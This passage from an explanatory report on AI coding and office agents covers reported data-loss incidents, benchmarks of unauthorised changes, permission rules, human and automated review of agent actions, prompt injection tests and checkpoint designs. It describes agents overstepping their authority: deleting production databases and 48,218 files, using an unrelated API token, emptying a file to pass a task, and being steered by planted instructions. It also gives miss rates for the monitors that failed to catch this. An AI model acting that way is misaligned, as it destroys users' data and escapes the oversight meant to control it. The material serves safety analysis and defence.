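| Misjudged scope | The action reaches further than the model expected | A missing filter marks all forty invoices |
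| Overeager action | The agent goes beyond what the user authorised in order to serve the user's goal | It also suspends the accounts of late payers |
| Outdated view | The system has changed since the agent last read it | A customer pays after the agent reads the ledger and still gets a reminder |
| Unexpected tool behaviour | The tool does something the model did not expect | Changing an invoice's status automatically emails the customer |

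In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in Codex. Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the home folder, to a temporary folder. It then mistakenly deleted the real home folder, where the user's own files are kept. Most of these cases occurred with full access switched on and the sandbox off.

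Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a November 2025 case in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later ran `rm -rf ~` to delete it. The shell expands an unquoted `~` to the path of the user's home folder, so the command targeted that folder instead.

Docker, which sells sandboxes, also reports that an investor let Claude Cowork delete temporary Office files while it tidied his wife's desktop, and the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. This case is hard to classify because the model may have misjudged what the folder contained or treated the permission as broader than it was.

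*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) separates destructive side effects, such as overwritten data, from irreversible actions that nobody confirmed, such as a payment. This division helps in judging how serious a failure is, but classifying failures by cause is more useful for preventing them, because different causes need different remedies. For example, rereading the ledger just before sending an email protects against acting on outdated information, but it won't stop an agent from suspending a customer's account.

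### Four reported incidents

In 2026, news outlets attributed four large data losses to AI agents, though one may not have involved an agent.

| Incident | Cause | Authority held | Missing barrier | Recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Overeager deletion with misjudged scope | A token for the whole hosting account | A delay or confirmation in the API | The host recovered the data | Statements by the founder and the host |
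| A comparison website, July | Wrong target: the live database in place of a disposable one | Direct access to the live database | A separate test database and a restricted login | Partial, from backups and other sources | One person's Reddit post |
| 48,218 project files, September | A cleanup script followed links into the live project | Permission to write and run scripts | A check of the script and a current copy elsewhere | None reported | One person's Reddit post, since deleted |
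| A Swedish television series, October | Human error, according to the broadcaster | No agent involved, according to the broadcaster | A working backup | A new edit from the raw footage | Unnamed sources, contradicted by the broadcaster |

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) that belonged to the production system. The agent found an API token in an unrelated file and used `curl` to send one delete request to Railway, the hosting company.

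PocketOS's founder published his account about 30 hours later, before he knew whether Railway could recover the data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway's account came after the recovery (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Both men had a stake in who was blamed. They agree on the request, the token's excessive power and the lack of a confirmation step, but differ on two other points.

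The first is whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane had created this one to manage web domains and wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation or environment. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but concedes that its website didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion. But he lists no ordinary token limited to a single kind of operation, so Crane's complaint is partly right.

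Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they had disappeared with the volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the request only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes it as apparently complete.

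The recovery didn't undo all the harm. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. The explanation is still plausible, since the agent was working in staging at the time.

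Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the API the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) recounts a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal comparison website and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

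The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database", which it empties and rebuilds. The agent specified the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding it from an old set of instructions in the project folder.

The reset ran on the wrong target and affected all 22 tables, which held user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. An outdated file made the damage worse, because its instructions were written before two of the tables existed and those tables disappeared completely. The developer recovered much of the content but had to rebuild and refill the site.

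In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) argues that losses of this kind are failures of the tools and not of the agents. He had a new version of Prisma to promote, but the argument has some force here. A command called `diff` sounds as if it only reads, and a tool could ask for confirmation before emptying a database that contains user accounts. But the agent still chose the wrong database, and the developer had given it a login that could erase everything.

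**The 48,000 files.** The third developer had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a mirror, a copy of the project for testing.

According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

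According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project. It took 103 seconds, about 540 files a second, so nobody could have stepped in once it had started. It also damaged the project's git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents, and the developer had no current copy on another machine.

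Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without an added Linux layer. Even with that layer, it would have protected the live project only if the project was outside the agent's working folder. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also report the incident, but both trace back to the same deleted post, so they add no evidence.

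Unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company gave an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished edit of an entire season of the television series *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed the newspaper's report on 14 October. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI.

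TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) and *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). The raw footage survived, but the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 was investigating itself, but its finding is better evidence than the anonymous claim, so the case shouldn't count as an agent failure.

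Collections of incidents repeat such errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports in its AI-generated summary significant data loss and the deletion of all backups, which the later recovery contradicts. A collection also can't show how often agents cause damage, because it leaves out the many runs that ended well and the losses nobody reported. An agent that deletes a database and apologises also attracts more press than one that overwrites a spreadsheet cell. Collections are still useful for finding kinds of failure to guard against.

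### Benchmarks that count unwanted changes

Benchmarks can provide rates, at least for their own tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user authorised. If *W* is the set of changes that the agent made and *A* the set it was allowed to make, then the unwanted changes are

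*D* = *W* \ *A*

that is, everything in *W* that is not in *A*. A program calculates *D* separately from whether the agent achieved the goal.

Every task contains a trap, which is an opportunity to make an unauthorised change. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage can also access an internal ticket about it, but isn't authorised to comment on that ticket. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted every task once. They achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

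Ambiguous requests account for much of this. In 45 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one object, such as two emails with the same subject. The prompt told the models to ask if a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of these runs. These tasks also inflate the 12.8% figure, because they have no goal to achieve and every run counts as successful. Without them, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

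Unauthorised changes were also more common when the target was part of a series or had related records in another tool, occurring in 21% to 22% of those runs compared with 9% to 11% in the other tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved about 88% of the goals, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The benchmark doesn't measure severity, so a stray comment on a ticket counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings. It does separately count changes visible outside the company, which occurred in 7.6% of runs.

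*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates from tests of coding agents on 150 tasks. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of the tasks on average but only 37.0% without causing a particular harm. In one task, the agent had to write a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the text if someone reruns it. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change.

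These figures don't show how often coding agents do harm in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only tasks in which an agent had already caused harm. Chen and colleagues had a model make small changes to existing tasks, up to five times each, until an agent completed the task and caused harm. From the cases where this worked, they chose the 150 that other models rated highest for quality. The models used for this search were all weaker than the ones in the final test, so the results do show that a stronger model doesn't automatically avoid the harms that weaker ones cause.

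Other benchmarks focus on overeager actions, which are actions the user didn't request. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents got the same request to tidy a folder, and three deleted `.env.old`, an old settings file of a type that often holds passwords. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that the full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

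Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do was removed from the prompt. The review suggests that the agent had been following that sentence rather than working out the limits from the task. Users can reduce this risk by stating the limits, as in "Change only the status column and email only these four customers." A benchmark prompt that spells out the limits mostly tests whether the agent follows instructions.

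*SNARE* (2026) adapts its scenarios to each agent to provoke overeager actions. It found them in 19.51% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs, covering four agents and five models. In one data-migration task, all four agent-model combinations shown leaked production passwords or keys. Like *VeriHarm-Bench*, *SNARE* searches for failures, so it will find more of them than ordinary work would.

More realistic tests are starting to appear. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) replays the beginning of a coding session, lets the agent continue and has other models judge only the continuation. The judges compare the agent's actions with the user's "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. One score measures how far the agent exceeded that mandate, and another measures the consequences, including whether anyone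 can reverse them. Deleting a spare log file and deleting a customer database could therefore get similar scores on the first measure but very different scores on the second.

### How small risks add up

Even a low error rate matters over a long run. If each action has a probability *p* of causing damage, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one damaging error in *n* actions is

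1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Chance of damage per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk of a damaging error at 1% over 1,000 actions, an agent would have to make such errors no more than about once in 100,000 actions. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured a general error rate.

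It is doubtful that an agent's errors are independent, because they tend to come in groups. An agent that misreads the date format on one invoice will probably misread it on all forty, and an agent that creates duplicates by mistake then has to delete them, which can cause another error. Suppose an agent averages one damaging error per 1,000 actions. If the errors are independent, about 63% of runs of that length contain at least one. If they always come in groups of ten, at most 10% of runs contain any, but each of those contains at least ten.

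The error rate also changes with the situation, as the SABench results for ambiguous requests show, so past successes are limited evidence that the next job will succeed. The developer who lost 48,218 files had seen ten jobs succeed. Even if all the jobs had been equally risky, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The eleventh job was also different because it involved deleting a folder full of junctions.

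Counting actions is itself imprecise. That cleanup script could have been a single tool call, yet it deleted 55,550 files.

### Succeeding every time

The ServiceNow tests counted the types of task that an agent completed in all ten versions. A similar measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 0.43. Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which in this example is almost 100%. It is a suitable measure when a programmer can test eight solutions and keep one that passes, but not when every attempt takes effect, such as when an agent sends emails to customers.

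Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^*k* in *τ-bench* (tau-bench, 2024). In the benchmark, a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, talks to a customer played by another model, and changes bookings or orders under a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so an attempt also fails if the model makes an unrequested change.

To estimate pass^*k*, the researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

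C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. If every task had offered the same independent 61% chance, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The actual figure was higher because the model completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A company could find out which tasks its agent completes reliably and limit it to those. Newer models score much higher than GPT-4o.

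METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. An agent with a ten-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours, though the agent itself may finish or fail in much less time. This figure is also easy to misread, as the number of hours a company can leave the agent alone.

The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. On the type of curve METR fits to its results, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would have a two-hour horizon at 80% and a horizon of about three minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is a rough extrapolation, because measuring such high reliability takes many tasks with almost no scoring errors.

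That curve doesn't show how long an agent can safely work unattended, because the time horizon is based only on whether attempts succeed. An attempt that deletes a production database counts as one failure, the same as an attempt that stops with an error message. An attempt that completes the task but also damages something counts as a success unless the scoring checks for that damage.

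## Checking that an action is authorised

An agent's login and sandbox often permit actions that nobody asked for, such as suspending the accounts of customers who pay late. To stop such an action before it runs, a person or a program has to compare it with the request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A git branch is a separate line of work on the same software, and it can exist on the user's computer, a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

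The deletion was related to the request, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The user also hadn't said what counts as old, or whether the agent could delete other people's work.

| Possible action | Related to the request? | Authorised by it? |
|---|---|---|
| List all branches with their dates | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the user's own local branches that are already merged | Yes | Probably |
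| Delete old branches on the shared server | Yes | Unclear, so the agent should ask |
| Delete a colleague's unfinished branch | Yes | No |

Anthropic's automated reviewer follows a strict principle here. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

A check can make two kinds of mistake, and researchers measure both:

miss rate = out-of-scope actions approved / all out-of-scope actions

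false-block rate = authorised actions blocked / all authorised actions

A check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so neither figure means much without the other.

### Fixed rules

The simplest check is a list of rules. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the call run. For the invoices, a company could allow `get_payment`, require a prompt for `send_email` and deny any command that begins with `rm`, which deletes files.

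According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. The harness enforces the rules, so nothing the model outputs can change them. Deny rules apply in every permission mode, even the one that skips permission prompts.

But a rule for shell commands only compares the text of a command with a pattern. A rule against deleting branches on the server would have prevented the incident above, but it would also block deletions the user wanted. A pattern can't match only old branches, and it can match only the user's own branches if their names include the owner. Anthropic also warns that these patterns are not a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold.

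Fixed controls can't express most of the security rules that developers write for their agents. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and found 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% had a matching control built into Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run `rails credentials`" by blocking that command, but no built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths and can't recognise a secret inside a file. Yan's search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files that Yan checked by hand, so the percentages cover only the rules it found.

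Both kinds of rule look the same in the file, and the developer gets no message about which kind the harness will enforce. A team can add its own code, such as a program that scans for passwords, but it first has to notice that the code is needed.

### Human approval

Users should be the best judges of whether an action is authorised, because they know what they meant, but in practice they get too many prompts to judge each one well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

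Many users reduce the number of permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, which covers almost anything a script can do (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

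In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how well people review these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, and the vendor recorded the answer. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. The published totals imply this breakdown:

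| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, though part of it could come from differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

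Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer connected to a live database. Every planted command was clearly dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how either reviewer handles a request like "clean up old branches", or how often auto mode blocks harmless work.

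The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with what users do when they have the choice. The plan figures are weaker evidence. Users may read plans more carefully, but they can also reject one because they prefer a different design.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

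Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Approving all of a task's effects at once would take fewer decisions than approving each command.

### Automated review

An automated reviewer is a language model whose only job is to decide whether a proposed action may run. Unlike a fixed rule, it can consider what the user wrote, and unlike a person, it doesn't get tired. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A quick first pass clears most actions, and a slower second pass reasons about the rest. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

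Codex reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer approved 713 of them. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The 99% approval rate is higher than that of Claude Code's users, so a high rate alone isn't evidence of careless reviewing. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in tests, but Trębacz and colleagues caution against treating it as a guarantee of security.

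Anthropic had earlier tested its reviewer on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, it took one user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the request didn't mention.

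In the same tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then at these rates the reviewer would block about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. About five in six blocks would be mistakes, so it matters that a block doesn't end the session.

Vague requests make it much harder for a reviewer to tell whether an action is authorised. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and its auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions.

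### When nobody has stated the limits

A newer study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, helps to explain such high miss rates. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks, which involve cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting files or branches. The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively, and didn't block them significantly more often than authorised ones.

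In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. According to the benchmark's answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

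The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Misses: original request | Misses: limits stated | False blocks: original request | False blocks: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate for the original requests is 67% here and 54% above because the reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. In three rounds with the same 24 out-of-scope actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

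Stronger reviewers didn't solve the problem. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, but only because that model refused to give verdicts in the second pass and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

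Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code left the system in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%.

These miss rates partly measure whether a reviewer could guess a rule it hadn't been given, and a person with the same information might have approved many of the same actions. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete, which an employee's instructions often won't be. But other tests suggest that unstated limits cause much of the trouble. *Overeager Coding Agents* found that Claude Code took more overeager actions when limits weren't stated, and also found a rise of 12 to 17 percentage points on every model that the agents shared. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*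 (2026) found that vague instructions mostly lead agents to guess instead of failing, and that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. The agents were barely more cautious when there were signs that an action could affect many systems.

An agent could ask the user about unclear limits before it starts. Yang and colleagues recommend this but didn't measure how often an agent would need to ask. If it asked about every detail, its questions would cause the same fatigue as approval requests.

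### When the request comes from a file

In a prompt injection, instructions come from a file or web page that the agent reads, not from the user. Suppose invoice 1017 contains an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. The employee never asked for that email, so a reviewer that compares actions with the user's own messages should block it. Claude Code also scans the material an agent reads and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

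Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both vendors' products in July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
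| Anthropic's latest models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Automated review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without a reviewer, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

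The comparison has other limits besides Anthropic's funding. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were not tailored to any of the models in the table. The lab used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI has also updated its reviewer since then. Finally, the ten tries at each scenario are not independent. If they tend to end the same way, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% in similar scenarios.

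Other tests have found higher rates. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against all 13 models it tested, at rates of 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker refine its attacks on simulated business services. About 25% of attacks succeeded even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent they tested. These results include older models, and DTap deliberately collects attacks that work, but they show that a rate measured on one set of attacks may not hold for another.

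Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem. Later in August, he reported that a security researcher had found a prompt injection that worked against auto mode.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Reviewers reduce the chance that an agent follows planted instructions. Another approach is to design the agent so that text from files and web pages can't choose its actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from 2025. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

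1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a short program. It never reads the files.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from a file, a second model extracts it. This model can't call tools, and its answer only fills in a variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a fixed policy uses these records to allow or deny the call.

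For one invoice, the plan might look like this:

```python
text = read_invoice(number=1017)
due = extract("the due date", text)
if due < today and get_payment(number=1017) is None:
    send_email(address=customer_record(1017).email, message=reminder(1017))
```

The planted sentence can't add a second email, because the planner finished the program before anything read the invoice. It can at most distort `due`, which could cause an unwarranted reminder. If the plan had instead taken the address from the invoice, the interpreter would have recorded this, and the policy could deny the email.

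However, the planner has to anticipate everything it might find, like the model that wrote a script before seeing the date format. It also can't plan for a request such as "do whatever the customers ask for in their replies", because the actions depend on text it isn't allowed to read.

This prevents agents from completing many tasks. AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. In tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The paper's own less restrictive design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let few attacks through.

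*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several designs on 15 open models, most of them small. In one design, Progent, the model writes a list of permissions for the task and ordinary code enforces it.

| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
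| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

Small models often can't write a valid CaMeL program. One failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. Stronger models should therefore lose less performance when using CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports smaller losses for the strongest models it tested, but still found a substantial loss when a single agent used CaMeL.

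CapLite, Xu and colleagues' proposed design, also fixes which changes the agent can make before the agent reads anything. It then allows a change only if the user's request contains every value that determines who or what the change affects, such as a recipient or an amount. In the invoice job, the employee asked for reminders without listing any addresses, so CapLite would have to ask for confirmation before sending them. The tests counted every such question as a failure, although a company may want to be asked.

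Planning ahead is harder when the agent works through the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to OSWorld, where a plan needed about 40 branches to cover what might appear on screen, compared with about four in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction, the new design solved 57% at least once in five attempts and 28% on the first attempt.

The security benefit is uncertain for agents with a shell. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to shell agents and found no measurable drop in successful attacks with either, though the result applies only to those adaptations. A likely difficulty is that a shell command or a click on the screen has no separate field showing whom it will affect, whereas a call to `send_email` has an address that a policy can check.

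## Undoing, delaying and safely repeating actions

Every check lets some harmful actions through, and an agent can make a mistake during a task the user authorised, such as marking the wrong row in the ledger. The harness therefore needs a way to restore the state from before a mistake, or to delay an action until someone can check it.

### What a checkpoint has to save

The invoice job leaves state in four places. The ledger and the agent's notes are stored in files, a Python process may hold the forty invoices in memory, the context contains the history of commands and results, and the mail service has a record of the emails it sent.

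Restoring only some of these can produce a combination that never existed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a harness restores the files but leaves a process running, the process still holds file contents that are no longer on disk. In the invoice job, the process could overwrite the restored ledger with its outdated copy.

The agent's history can also stop matching the files. *Safe to Resume* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs a vulnerable file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If a recovery restores the files from before the repair but the conversation from after the tests, the agent may submit the vulnerable file without testing it again.

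Products differ in what their checkpoints save. LangGraph, a library for building agent workflows, saves messages and intermediate results but no files. The coding agent Cline saves the project's files and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, a sandbox service, saves a sandbox's files and memory together. Wu and colleagues restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five such products. In 67% of the runs, something relevant to the task lay outside the checkpoint and was in a different version after the restore. In 28%, the restored parts contradicted each other. Neither problem occurred with E2B. Such mismatches don't always make the agent fail.

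Saving more usually takes longer. Dong and colleagues released their own system, DeltaBox, in May 2026, and the figures below come from the version they presented in November. The ranges are typical values, and the single figures are averages they measured while agents searched for software repairs.

| Method | Saves files | Saves running processes | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
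| Git, with a second working copy | Yes | No | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s |
| File-system snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Yes | No | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s |
| Process checkpoint (CRIU) with a copy of the files | Yes | Yes | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Virtual-machine snapshot (Firecracker) | No | Yes | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms |
| Virtual-machine snapshot with its disk (E2B) | Yes | Yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
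| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 11 ms | 1.9 ms |

CRIU is a Linux tool that writes a running program's memory and its list of open files to disk. None of the six methods saves anything on an outside system.

The difference between these times would hardly matter for an agent that makes one checkpoint before editing a ledger, because the model itself takes seconds to respond. Speed matters when an agent searches by trying an action, going back and trying another. In the DeltaBox tests, each search averaged 26 checkpoints and 28 restores, which took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

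### Copy-on-write and forking

DeltaBox is fast because it copies little data. Between two steps of a search, an average of 12.2% of the process's memory changed, and only about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox therefore uses copy-on-write, in which two versions share data until one changes part of it, and the system then copies only that part.

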